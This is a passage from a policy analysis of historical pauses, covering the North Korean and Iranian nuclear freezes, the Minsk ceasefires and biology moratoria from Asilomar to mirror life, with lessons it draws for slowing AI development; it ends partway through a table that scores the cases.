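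A more cautious estimate leaves those reactors out. The small reactor could make roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, so eight more years of operation would have yielded enough for about eight bombs. With the plutonium in the rods and the one or two bombs' worth it already had, North Korea could have had enough for 14 to 16 bombs by 2002. It got the rods back when the deal ended, so the freeze only delayed its access to that plutonium. But the freeze permanently deprived North Korea of the eight bombs' worth that the small reactor would have made in those years. It also deprived North Korea of whatever the large reactors would have produced, because they fell into ruin during the freeze and were never completed.

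Washington made poor use of the eight years. The new reactors were originally due in 2003, but by mid-2002 the project was far behind, and the Congressional Research Service called the process very slow. After North Korea fired a long-range missile over Japan in 1998, former defense secretary William Perry led a policy review that recommended further agreements. According to the Arms Control Association, the Clinton administration was close to an agreement when George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000. Bush began his own review and had not finished it when American intelligence found evidence of the centrifuge program in 2002.

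The United States had also prepared badly for the freeze to end. Bush administration officials admitted that the intensity of North Korea's restart surprised them, although the rods had sat in storage at Yongbyon throughout the freeze. They had cut off the oil, North Korea's main immediate reason to keep the freeze, without a plan to secure the plutonium.

Even a better-run policy might not have persuaded North Korea to give up its weapons. Hecker (2010), in *Policy Forum 10-055*, argues that the weapons had become central to its diplomatic power. Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, visited Yongbyon in November 2010, where his hosts showed him a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges.

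### The plant Iran finished during the talks

In 2003 Iran was close to being referred to the Security Council for hidden nuclear work. On October 21 it agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment "as defined by the IAEA", a definition that proved very important.

Before centrifuges can enrich uranium, a plant has to turn processed ore, called yellowcake, into a gas. Iran was building such a plant at Isfahan. Jenkins, who was Britain's ambassador to the IAEA at the time, writes in *Did Hassan Rouhani Dupe Europe in 2003?* that the Europeans hoped the definition of "enrichment" would cover it. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, instead limited the definition to operating and installing centrifuges and to the facilities that house them. Iran could therefore finish the Isfahan plant and keep making centrifuges. The Europeans needed thirteen months to close these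 gaps, with a new agreement in Paris in November 2004.

In a speech to senior officials, probably in October or November 2004, Iran's chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, explained how Iran had used the time. *Nuclear Decision-Making in Iran* (Kane, 2006) quotes him as saying that "by creating a calm environment" Iran had managed to complete the work at Isfahan. Iran had about 150 centrifuges when the talks began and about 500 by the time he spoke. He also said that Iran had agreed to suspend work only in areas where it had no technical problems.

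Rouhani's longer-term aim was for Iran to master the production of nuclear fuel. In *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier*, a translation of the speech, Rouhani (2005) says that Iran needed time to do this, and that the world would then have to accept Iran's fuel production, as it had accepted Pakistan's bomb and Brazil's enrichment. He also says that Iran had already decided to suspend part of its work and admit more inspections, with or without a European deal. The Europeans had promised to keep the case out of the Security Council in return for these steps.

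The Washington Times (2006) reported Rouhani's speech as a boast that Iran had duped the Europeans. Jenkins rejects that reading, because the agreement allowed the work at Isfahan and the Europeans spent a year trying to change it. He is right about the terms. The Europeans could see the plant being built but had not secured a promise to stop it. Rouhani also had reason to make the talks sound clever. He was defending them to skeptical colleagues, and a journal he edited published the speech in September 2005, just after he lost his post to a harder-line government.

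Iran used the time less well outside its nuclear plants. Its leaders wanted to prepare the public and the economy for sanctions, but Rouhani conceded that they could not change a whole economy in six months.

The arrangement broke down in 2005. In March the Europeans rejected an Iranian proposal for limited enrichment under close monitoring, and in August Iran restarted its plant at Isfahan. In April 2006 Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to 3.5 percent, the level used in power reactors. The Europeans had gained two years without a crisis in the Security Council and learned much more about Iran's past work, but they had not obtained a lasting limit on enrichment.

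### Iran's inspected limits and their collapse

The nuclear deal of July 2015 took a different approach. It let Iran go on enriching, but under limits and close inspection. Its negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's *breakout time*, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Roughly,

breakout time = enrichment work left to do ÷ (number of centrifuges × work each does per year).

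Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 standard units of work, and each of Iran's basic centrifuges did about 0.9 units a year. Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 of them. Running them all would have taken 5,000 / (19,000 × 0.9) = 0.29 years, or three and a half months, and less if Iran used its stock of partly enriched uranium. The deal left 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment, which would have taken 5,000 / (5,060 × 0.9) = 1.1 years to do the same work.

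Starting with partly enriched uranium shortens the time needed to make weapons-grade material, because most of the enrichment work is done at low concentrations. Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021) explains that the deal therefore also capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and the stock at 300 kilograms. By January 2016 Iran had eliminated 98 percent of its uranium stock, removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and taken out the core of a reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Inspectors also monitored uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so to cheat, Iran would have needed secret sources of uranium and centrifuges as well as a secret plant.

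Official estimates of breakout time show the effect of these limits and of their collapse after President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018.

| Date | Estimated breakout time | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 2 to 3 months | About 19,000 centrifuges |
| From 2016, under the limits | About 12 months | 5,060 centrifuges enriching |
| December 2020 | 3 to 4 months | Beyond the limits since 2019 |
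| March 2022 | As little as 1 week | Enriching to 60 percent |
| May 2025 | Probably less than 1 week | Large stock at 60 percent |

These estimates cover only the bomb material, and building a working weapon takes longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) says that the limits would have kept Iran at least a year away from having the material for ten years or more. The delay lasted about three and a half years, from early 2016 until Iran began to exceed the limits in mid-2019.

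A return to the deal would not have restored the full year. The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials judged Iran had learned too much from running better centrifuges. CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* gives the same reason and adds the experience Iran gained from enriching to 60 percent. Iran could dismantle the machines and dilute the uranium, but its engineers would still know how to do the work.

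In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not let inspectors back into the plants. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's estimate of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium dates from June 13, 2025, and that the agency cannot say where the material is now. That amount may be enough for ten weapons.

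A second war began on February 28, 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that called for Iran to dilute this uranium under IAEA supervision (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, *IAEA chief confirms inspections of Iran nuclear sites*, 2026). The memorandum expired after sixty days, on August 17, without the planned peace talks taking place, according to MercoPress (*The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened*, 2026).

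On September 9 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), little is likely to follow, because Russia and China opposed the vote and hold vetoes. Iran says it will accept inspections as part of a wider agreement. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency told its board in November that its only inspections of the past quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran almost certainly has far fewer working centrifuges than before the bombing, and the IAEA said in June that Iran was not enriching uranium. But nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with confidence, because they don't know how much usable uranium it has or how many centrifuges it could assemble.

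### The Minsk ceasefires

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in early 2014 and backed an armed separatist revolt in the eastern region of Donbas. Ukraine agreed to ceasefires in Minsk in September 2014 and February 2015, each time during or after a serious military defeat. The agreements required both sides to pull heavy weapons back from the front and Ukraine to give the separatist areas a special status. Ukraine would eventually regain control of its border with Russia.

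Neither ceasefire limited the size, training or equipment of either country's army. The fighting slowed but never stopped, and unarmed monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe reported violations along the front. Separatists often restricted the monitors' movements, including near the Russian border, and the monitors had no mandate to watch Russian bases or factories.

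Ukraine had much to gain from more time. In March 2014 its acting defense minister told parliament that only about 6,000 of its 41,000 ground troops were ready for combat. Over the next seven years Ukraine raised defense spending, created special operations forces and rotated hundreds of thousands of soldiers through the Donbas, which gave it a large reserve of veterans. Britain trained more than 22,000 Ukrainian soldiers and Canada more than 30,000. The United States gave over $2.5 billion in military aid, including Javelin anti-tank missiles from 2018. Ukraine did less about ammunition. Explosions at its depots destroyed large stocks of shells, and it built little capacity to replace them.

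Russia prepared too, forming new divisions near Ukraine's border, gaining combat experience in Syria and opening a bridge to Crimea. It also increased its foreign reserves from about $360 billion in 2015 to about $630 billion in early 2022, partly as protection against sanctions. Western governments froze roughly half of those reserves within days of the full invasion in February 2022.

When Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine held Kyiv and kept its government, which is a threshold gain. Its relative gain is much harder to measure. Russia far outspent Ukraine throughout, but its army planned the invasion badly, and Ukraine received foreign help that it could not have counted on in 2015.

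In December 2022 Angela Merkel, who helped negotiate both ceasefires as German chancellor, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that Minsk had been "an attempt to give Ukraine time". In the translation reproduced by *Former German Chancellor Angela Merkel comes clean on Minsk* (2022), she added that Russia could easily have won in early 2015 and that she doubted NATO countries could have helped Ukraine then as much as they were helping in late 2022. Petro Poroshenko, Ukraine's president when it signed, said in June 2022 that his country had used the agreements to rebuild its army and economy.

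Vladimir Putin replied that Russia should perhaps have started earlier, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Should have started earlier* (2022) reports. If he meant it, he was reasoning like the declining state in Powell's model, which does better to attack before its rival grows stronger. But Merkel's words also gave him an excuse for the invasion, since he could say the West had never meant to make peace. For years, each side had blamed the other for failing to carry out the agreements, as UnHerd notes.

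Germany's conduct before 2022 gives little support to the idea that Merkel mainly wanted to let Ukraine arm. In February 2015 she publicly opposed sending Ukraine weapons, and Germany kept to that policy until the full invasion. Germany also backed a new gas pipeline from Russia. In a debate the German Marshall Fund published as *How Wrong Was Angela Merkel’s Foreign Policy?*, the Green politician Marieluise Beck says Germany was not prepared to combine diplomacy with a policy of strength.

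In the same interview, Merkel also called her policy an attempt to prevent the war. Taha (2022), in *Merkel defends decisions on Russian energy*, reports that she acknowledged more should have been done to counter Russia. Most likely, she wanted to stop a Ukrainian defeat in 2015, hoped for a settlement, and gave the extra time more importance once Ukraine had used it well. Ukraine's leaders probably did want time to rebuild from the start, given the state of their army. Like Rouhani, Merkel and Poroshenko were answering critics who thought they had conceded too much, and claiming to have bought time made their concessions look farsighted.

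### One path or all of them

North Korea's plutonium and uranium programs were alternative routes to a bomb. When an agreement freezes the faster route,

time bought = time by the fastest open route − time by the frozen route.

In 1994 North Korea could have had several more bombs' worth of plutonium within months, while its uranium program was years from producing anything. A freeze on plutonium alone was therefore worth a lot. It would have been worth less if North Korea had moved enough engineers and money to centrifuges to speed up its uranium program.

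Isfahan and the centrifuges were successive steps in the same process, so the same calculation does not apply. If the conversion plant needs another year of work and the centrifuges have nothing to enrich until it is ready, a one-year halt to enrichment hardly delays the program, because engineers can finish the plant in the meantime. A freeze of this kind has to cover the slowest unfinished step, which is the one the rival will least want to give up. Rouhani's remark that Iran suspended only what already worked should have worried the Europeans more than the new centrifuges.

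An agreement that covers every route to a weapon and every step along the way avoids both problems, but only if somebody can check compliance. The biological weapons ban covered everything but had no inspectors, so it restrained only the countries that chose to obey it. North Korea's freeze covered much less, yet it stopped the plutonium work for eight years because inspectors were at the plants. A narrow freeze with inspectors is usually better than a broad one without them, provided planners assume the rival is working on everything the freeze leaves out and keep preparing for that.

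The 2015 Iran nuclear deal came close to covering everything because uranium enrichment has bottlenecks that inspectors can watch, such as mines and centrifuge workshops. Biological weapons work has few such bottlenecks, since a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax. Checking an AI slowdown would depend heavily on whether computing has better bottlenecks than biology does.

Where the material goes also matters. North Korea kept its fuel rods in storage at Yongbyon, and within about two years of expelling the inspectors it may have made six to eight bombs from them. Iran had shipped out or diluted nearly all of its enriched uranium and dismantled most of its centrifuges. After it began breaking the limits in 2019, it took almost three years to get within a week of having enough material for a bomb.

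## Deciding what a pause must answer and when it ends: moratoria in biology

Several times since 1974, biologists have paused their own experiments or governments have stopped funding them. The scientists competed for discoveries and sometimes patents, but few feared that a hostile laboratory would use the pause to overtake them, and nobody set up inspections. The cases are therefore weak evidence on how to make a rival keep to a pause.

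Moratoria in biology are better evidence on how to run a pause. When a pause among colleagues lasts three times as long as planned, or ends with the original argument unsettled, a cheating enemy can't be the cause. The problem is more likely to lie in the question the pause was meant to answer or in its *exit condition*, which is the event, finding or date that is supposed to end it.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

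In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and settled in people's intestines, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier way to make *recombinant DNA* (DNA joined from different organisms) and copy it in bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to do the kind of experiment Berg had postponed.

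In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in the leading scientific journals. They asked biologists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: those that gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and those that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to sponsor experiments on the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They had thus specified the work to stop, the question to answer and roughly when people would meet to answer it. As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the request.

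In February 1975, seven months after the letter, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide how to do the experiments without letting a dangerous organism escape. Most were molecular biologists, but the organizers also invited a few lawyers and 16 journalists. Some participants doubted that the question could be answered. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now argued for resuming work without special rules, because nobody could measure the risk. On the last evening the lawyers explained who might have to pay if a laboratory infection spread, which made participants more willing to accept rules. The next morning nearly everyone voted to let most work resume, under precautions that increased with the estimated risk, and to keep deferring a few experiments.

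The precautions combined two barriers. *Physical containment* keeps organisms in the laboratory, and in the final rules it ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory of the kind built for germ warfare research. *Biological containment*, which Sydney Brenner promoted at the meeting, relies on organisms too weak to live anywhere else. If the two barriers fail independently,

chance of spread ≤ chance of escape × chance of survival outside.

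A laboratory with less secure facilities could therefore make up for this by using a weaker bacterium. Under the rules, a biologist could copy random pieces of mouse DNA at level P3 in specially weakened bacteria. Monkey DNA, which was more likely to carry viruses that infect people, required either P4 or bacteria that had also passed tests in animals.

The weakened bacteria did not exist yet, so Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, set out to make an *E. coli* that depended on a chemical rarely found outside the laboratory. An early version survived without the chemical by producing a slimy coat, so his group removed that ability too. The finished strain, which he named χ1776, also died in bile and could not make a component of its own DNA. NIH required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million keep the foreign DNA alive outside the laboratory, so a spill of ten milliliters of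 dense culture, around 10 billion bacteria, would leave at most about 100 survivors. NIH certified χ1776 in December 1976, almost two years after Asilomar, but researchers complained that it was hard to grow.

NIH had issued its guidelines that June, 23 months after Berg's letter. They banned six kinds of experiment, including work with genes for powerful toxins and the deliberate release of engineered organisms. They also created local committees to check proposed experiments. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) notes that an institution that takes NIH money has to apply the guidelines to all its recombinant DNA work, whoever pays for it. Companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow them.

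### What the risk experiments found

The rules came before most of the evidence. In 1977 specialists on gut bacteria met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that even a deliberate effort could hardly turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, kept in laboratories since the 1920s, into an epidemic germ. Such specialists had long known most of this, but few molecular biologists had thought to ask them.

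Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH ran the most direct test. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli* and then fed the bacteria to mice or injected them. If bacteria could pass on a virus this way, the mice should have caught it. The live bacteria did not infect them. Critics objected that some of the purified recombinant DNA did cause infections when injected, and that one virus could not represent all hazards. But even that DNA was far less infectious than the virus. Rowe and Martin published the results in 1979, almost five years after Berg's letter had asked for such work. The rules caused part of the delay, because they classed the experiment as dangerous enough to need a P4 laboratory.

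NIH relaxed the guidelines at the start of 1979 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. NIH could relax them because it had tied each level of precaution to an estimate of risk, which new evidence could change. A planner who expects to start with strict limits should probably first fund the experiments that could justify lifting them, and make sure the limits do not block those experiments.

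The safety rules delayed some laboratories and changed who won the 1978 race among several groups to make human insulin in bacteria. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to copy the human gene, which required a P4 laboratory, so it borrowed one at the British defense site at Porton Down. After weeks there, the group found that rat DNA had contaminated its samples. Genentech and its partners also followed the rules, but they had built the gene from chemicals, which the strictest rules did not cover, and they made human insulin first.

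### What Asilomar left out

Critics have complained ever since that the meeting considered too narrow a question. The organizers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and almost everyone who voted had a professional interest in resuming work. Senator Edward Kennedy said within months that scientists were making public policy in private.

Berg replied in later years that in 1975 gene therapy and similar uses were too speculative to discuss usefully, while the safety question was urgent and the people in the room could answer it. He also pointed out that the journalists could report what they liked once the meeting was over. He has a good case on ethics, because a meeting that had to agree about human genetic engineering would not have finished in four days, and the pause did not stop anyone from discussing that subject elsewhere.

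His reply is less convincing about the public's role. In the summer of 1976, when Harvard planned a P3 laboratory, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium. It appointed a board of residents without expertise in the field, who spent months questioning scientists and then recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. The board showed that nonscientists could judge the issue. If the organizers had involved some earlier, they might have avoided a second pause over a question they thought they had settled. In 1978 the government added more public members to the NIH committee that oversaw the guidelines.

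Asilomar's most serious omission was security. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was building a hidden weapons program that would use the new methods. A session on weapons would hardly have uncovered the program, but containment rules could not protect against a state that wanted dangerous organisms.

The narrow question did produce a durable institution. NIH did not propose to replace the guidelines until August 2026, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) calls them the basis of much of today's biosafety system. The new policy would cover work with any known or potential biological hazard, whether or not it is genetically modified.

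### The bird flu halt of 2012

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. People had caught the natural virus mostly from birds and very rarely from each other, but it killed about 60 percent of those infected, according to an estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service.

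The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether journals should publish the two papers. The board first recommended leaving out some details. On January 20, 2012, while the argument continued, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They said they wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments and other organizations discuss it.

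The research resumed after a year. In February, during the halt, the World Health Organization (WHO) convened a group of mostly scientists, which recommended extending the halt and publishing the papers in full. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that the advisory board met again that spring, heard senior health officials argue for publication, and voted to publish both papers. In the same weeks, the government ordered its agencies to review *dual-use* research, which someone could misuse to cause harm. In July, the WHO issued guidance on laboratory safety for the altered viruses.

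In January 2013 the researchers declared that their aims had been met in some countries, and that scientists elsewhere should wait for their governments to set conditions. The United States set its conditions a month later, listing the criteria that H5N1 projects had to meet to get funding.

The halt therefore produced guidance and a funding rule, a reasonable result for a year in a small field. But it did little to settle whether the experiments were worth the risk, and within two years scientists were having the same argument again. The researchers had set out to explain their work, which did not require measuring how often laboratories have accidents or testing whether safer methods could give the same information. Shea (2014), in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, notes that they regarded the original experiments as already safe.

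### The gain-of-function pause, 2014 to 2017

*Gain of function* literally means any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, so it includes much harmless biology. The pause of October 17, 2014, was narrower. The U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more able to spread among them through the air. The pause did not cover computer modeling or most work with natural viruses.

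Several accidents had made officials nervous. That summer dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus. In July about twenty people, most of them academics, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to press for change. Some wanted a moratorium, but others thought this too hostile to research, so the group called for a proper assessment of risks and benefits. Undark reports that hundreds of scientists signed the group's statement and hundreds signed a rival one that expressed confidence in existing safety standards.

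NIH's infectious disease institute sent letters about 18 grants or contracts to 14 institutions. It had issued 1,008 grants the year before, so the pause directly affected a small field. Officials could exempt work they judged urgently necessary for public health or national security. By December NIH had exempted seven of the 18, mostly studies of MERS. By the end it had paused 21 projects in all and exempted ten.

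The pause also affected scientists it was not meant for. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, told Undark that all his lab's seasonal flu work went on hold, although he had not proposed to create a new virus. Christopher Brooke, in Illinois, lost a few months of work on a strain he considered low-risk. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist who attended the July meeting, called the pause "a knee-jerk reaction" in Scientific American.

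The plan that the U.S. Government (2014) published with the pause allowed six months for advice and three for writing a policy. The pause would end when the government adopted that policy. The advice actually took 19 months and the policy another 19.

The advisory board could not easily move fast, because the government had dismissed its longest-serving members that July and the board had to wait for a study of risks and benefits that NIH had commissioned from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. Gryphon's report, about a thousand pages long, found that only a small part of gain-of-function work could create a virus much more dangerous than the natural strains that laboratories already handled. Because nobody had good figures on human error in laboratories, Gryphon could mostly estimate only how risky an altered virus was compared with a natural one, not how likely a pandemic was.

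A pause could have helped to close that gap. The government had three years to make laboratories report accidents in a standard form to a single office. But the Congressional Research Service found in 2025 that reporting rules still varied and that no single database held the results. In August 2026 NIH proposed a standard template for incident reports, according to its summary of the draft biosafety policy (NIH, 2026).

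In May 2016 the board advised extra review before funding for a small class of experiments, those likely to produce a virus that was both very harmful and able to spread uncontrollably among people. It said some studies should not go ahead at all because their benefits could not justify the risk, but it did not recommend a general ban. The White House turned this advice into guidance for all agencies in January 2017. That December the health department published its own framework, usually called P3CO, and NIH lifted the pause.

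### Four projects in seven years

Reviewers considered only four projects under the new framework, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a web page of the health department's office for emergency preparedness that lists every case. They accepted two with changes and rejected the proposed virus enhancement in the other two. The two they accepted were flu projects that had won funding in 2013 and lost it because of the pause. So only two new projects came up for review between the end of 2017 and 2024.

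The two older projects were delayed for longer than the pause itself. NIH released their money in 2019, and support for one of them ended in August 2020. The laboratories could spend their grants on other research in the meantime, so the pause didn't shut them down, but they waited more than four years before they could do the experiments that expert reviewers had approved.

Critics take the low number as a sign that the framework let dangerous work through. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported critics' objections that officials judged proposals largely in secret and that the rules did not cover work without government funding. The Congressional Research Service adds that only the health department ever set up a review under the 2017 guidance. It also cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens is done in the private sector. The framework therefore depended heavily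 on NIH staff, who decided which proposals to send for review.

The best-known dispute is about experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which NIH helped to fund. Researchers there took spike proteins, which attach a virus to its host's cells, from eight other coronaviruses and put them into a bat virus. The new viruses could infect human cells. NIH decided that neither the pause nor the later framework applied. Defenders of that decision argue that the original bat virus could infect human cells too, so the change had not made it more transmissible. Critics think the pause should have stopped exactly this kind of work. The wording made coverage depend on what researchers could reasonably expect before they began, and the applicants and their funder were best able to judge that.

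Officials had a reasonable defense. Supporters of the existing rules say there were few reviews because few laboratories do such work. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who served on the advisory board, estimates that there are perhaps a dozen such laboratories worldwide. The health department says confidential review lets experts criticize a proposal candidly. Carrie Wolinetz, a former senior NIH official, told the Senate in written testimony that policy seldom moves as fast as science but that American oversight had kept changing as new threats appeared (Wolinetz 2024).

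The number of reviews isn't enough to settle this. A low count could mean that the danger was rare, that staff missed it, or that scientists avoided work that might trigger a review. Knowing how many proposals staff considered and did not refer would have helped, but NIH did not publish that number.

Review was also slow enough to act as a ban. A scientist who spoke to Undark anonymously applied to NIH in February 2022 to study mutations in the virus that causes COVID-19, using a weakened strain. The team argued that the project did not need special review, but NIH overruled them. With no template for the required documents, the team took until January 2024 to finish them. That July, the reviewers turned the project down, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. Oversight can therefore miss some research that should be reviewed while holding up other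 research.

### A suspension without an end date

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a broader policy, to take effect a year later. It extended review to more pathogens and made research institutions responsible for spotting risky work. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and a leading critic of the old rules, gave the new policy an A minus. He regretted that the public would still not get detailed information about approved projects.

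President Trump replaced that policy almost as soon as it was due to begin. His executive order of May 5, 2025, suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and required officials to write a new policy within 120 days. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy. The new policy is dated July 20, 2026, more than fourteen months after the order.

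*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments with a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or reviving an extinct one, if the outcome could seriously harm society. Work that only might lead to such an outcome must go to a new independent review body. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. The policy covers any germ that can cause harm, while the 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus.

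Many scientists think this is too vague. Under a footnote, officials should weigh the possible medical benefits of research against its harm, but the table beside it lists the research as simply prohibited. Lipsitch told a reporter that agencies could apply the policy either too loosely or too strictly, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should pay for safer facilities and training rather than risk banning research that helps treat disease. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, presented the explicit ban as the main achievement (NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)).

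The new policy did not end the suspension. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that paused projects must wait until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. The policy allowed 120 days for the guidance and 90 for the body, so both were due by mid-November. By early December, ASPR had announced only that a federally funded research center would run the review body, with details to follow. Huxiu, a Chinese news site, reports that NIH paused 40 projects in 2025 and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually curable.

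Governments and scientists have thus overrun their own schedules three times.

| Pause | Planned length | Actual length | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until a meeting in early 1975 | 7 months for most work | The meeting's decision |
| Bird flu, 2012 | 60 days | 12 months | The researchers' decision |
| Gain of function, 2014 | Under 12 months | 38 months | A new federal policy |
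| Gain of function, 2025 | 4 months to a new policy | 19 months by December 2026 | A policy, guidance and a review body |

The pause that ended on time had a date for a decision, and the people deciding wanted their experiments back, which gave them reason both to hurry and to be lenient. In 2014 and 2025, the officials who had to write the rules lost nothing by being late, and the waiting scientists could not end the pause. A fixed end date would have put pressure on the officials, but it would also have let the work resume if they failed. A better exit condition would set an interim rule in case the deadline is missed. For example, low-risk projects might restart under the old review while the most dangerous ones stayed suspended. Such a rule might have let much of the tuberculosis work resume.

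### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about *mirror bacteria*, which nobody could yet make. Many of the molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things use only one form of each. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, for instance. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and the microbes that eat bacteria could probably not digest it. It would have trouble finding usable food, but if it could live on the nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

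The 38 scientists proposed that nobody should create mirror life unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be exceptionally dangerous. Some of them had been working toward mirror cells and gave up that goal. The condition puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build one and sets no end date. Rowe and Martin could test their altered bacteria on mice in a sealed room, but the decisive test of a mirror bacterium would require making one, which the proposal rules out. Researchers can still gather some evidence by checking how immune cells respond to mirror molecules and which mirror nutrients ordinary organisms can use.

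The timing is unusually good. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that the first mirror organism is ten to thirty years away, so almost nobody has to give up current work and there is time to prepare defenses. Some of that preparation has begun. In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described research that may make it possible to detect mirror organisms.

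Agreement on the goal came quickly. Scientists repeated the call at a meeting in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, and further conferences followed in Paris and Manchester. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Huxiu reports that no government has yet passed a law against creating them, so private laboratories remain free to try.

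Scientists agree much less about the steps that lead to a mirror organism. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that mirror molecules could lead to better medicines, partly because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists now make them piece by piece, which is expensive. A mirror *ribosome*, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell, would make them far more cheaply, but it would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build. In 2022 a Chinese group led by Ting Zhu made a mirror enzyme that could make the long RNA strands from which a ribosome is built.

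Some biologists want research to stop before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, because banning the last step gains little time once the slowest step is done. A freeze on Iran's centrifuges needed to cover the plant at Isfahan for the same reason. Chemists who work on drugs answer that a ribosome in a test tube is not alive and can't spread, and that an early ban would deprive patients of real benefits to prevent a danger that is still decades away. The 2026 American policy doesn't settle the question, since it covers only mirror organisms. Drawing the line will probably get harder as the work advances, because a company already selling drugs made with a mirror ribosome would have much more to lose than a laboratory that has only planned one.

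## Scoring the cases and asking what carries over to AI

Fourteen of the delays have run long enough to score. The American research suspension of 2025 and the pause on mirror life are too recent, and the Ten Year Rule does not belong with the others because Britain only assumed it had time.

Each row scores one actor. Relative gain subtracts what the actor gave up for the delay. Threshold gain depends on what the actor had to do, such as survive an air attack, hold a capital or run an experiment safely. "Disputed" marks scores that experts disagree on or that depend heavily on what one chooses to count.

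| Actor and delay | Relative gain | Threshold gain | Use of what was feasible | Funding | Checking of the rival | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain after Munich, 1938–39 | Air yes, land no | Disputed | Good in the air, poor on land | Late for the army | Had estimates, never compared them | None |
| Britain and France, winter 1939–40 | No | No | Mixed | Partly refused | Missed the new German plan | None |
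| United States, naval treaties | Disputed | Disputed | Good in learning, poor in ships | Poor until 1933 | No inspections | End date |
| Soviet Union, 1939–41 | Probably no | Disputed | Good in factories, poor in the army | Ample | Dismissed warnings | Ten-year term, broken early |
| United States, test moratorium, 1958–61 | No | Nevada yes, Pacific no | Poor | Poor | Missed Soviet preparations | One year, then open |
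| United States, no tests since 1992 | Disputed | Yes so far | Good in physics, poor in factories | Ample for laboratories | Good except for very small tests | Yearly certification |
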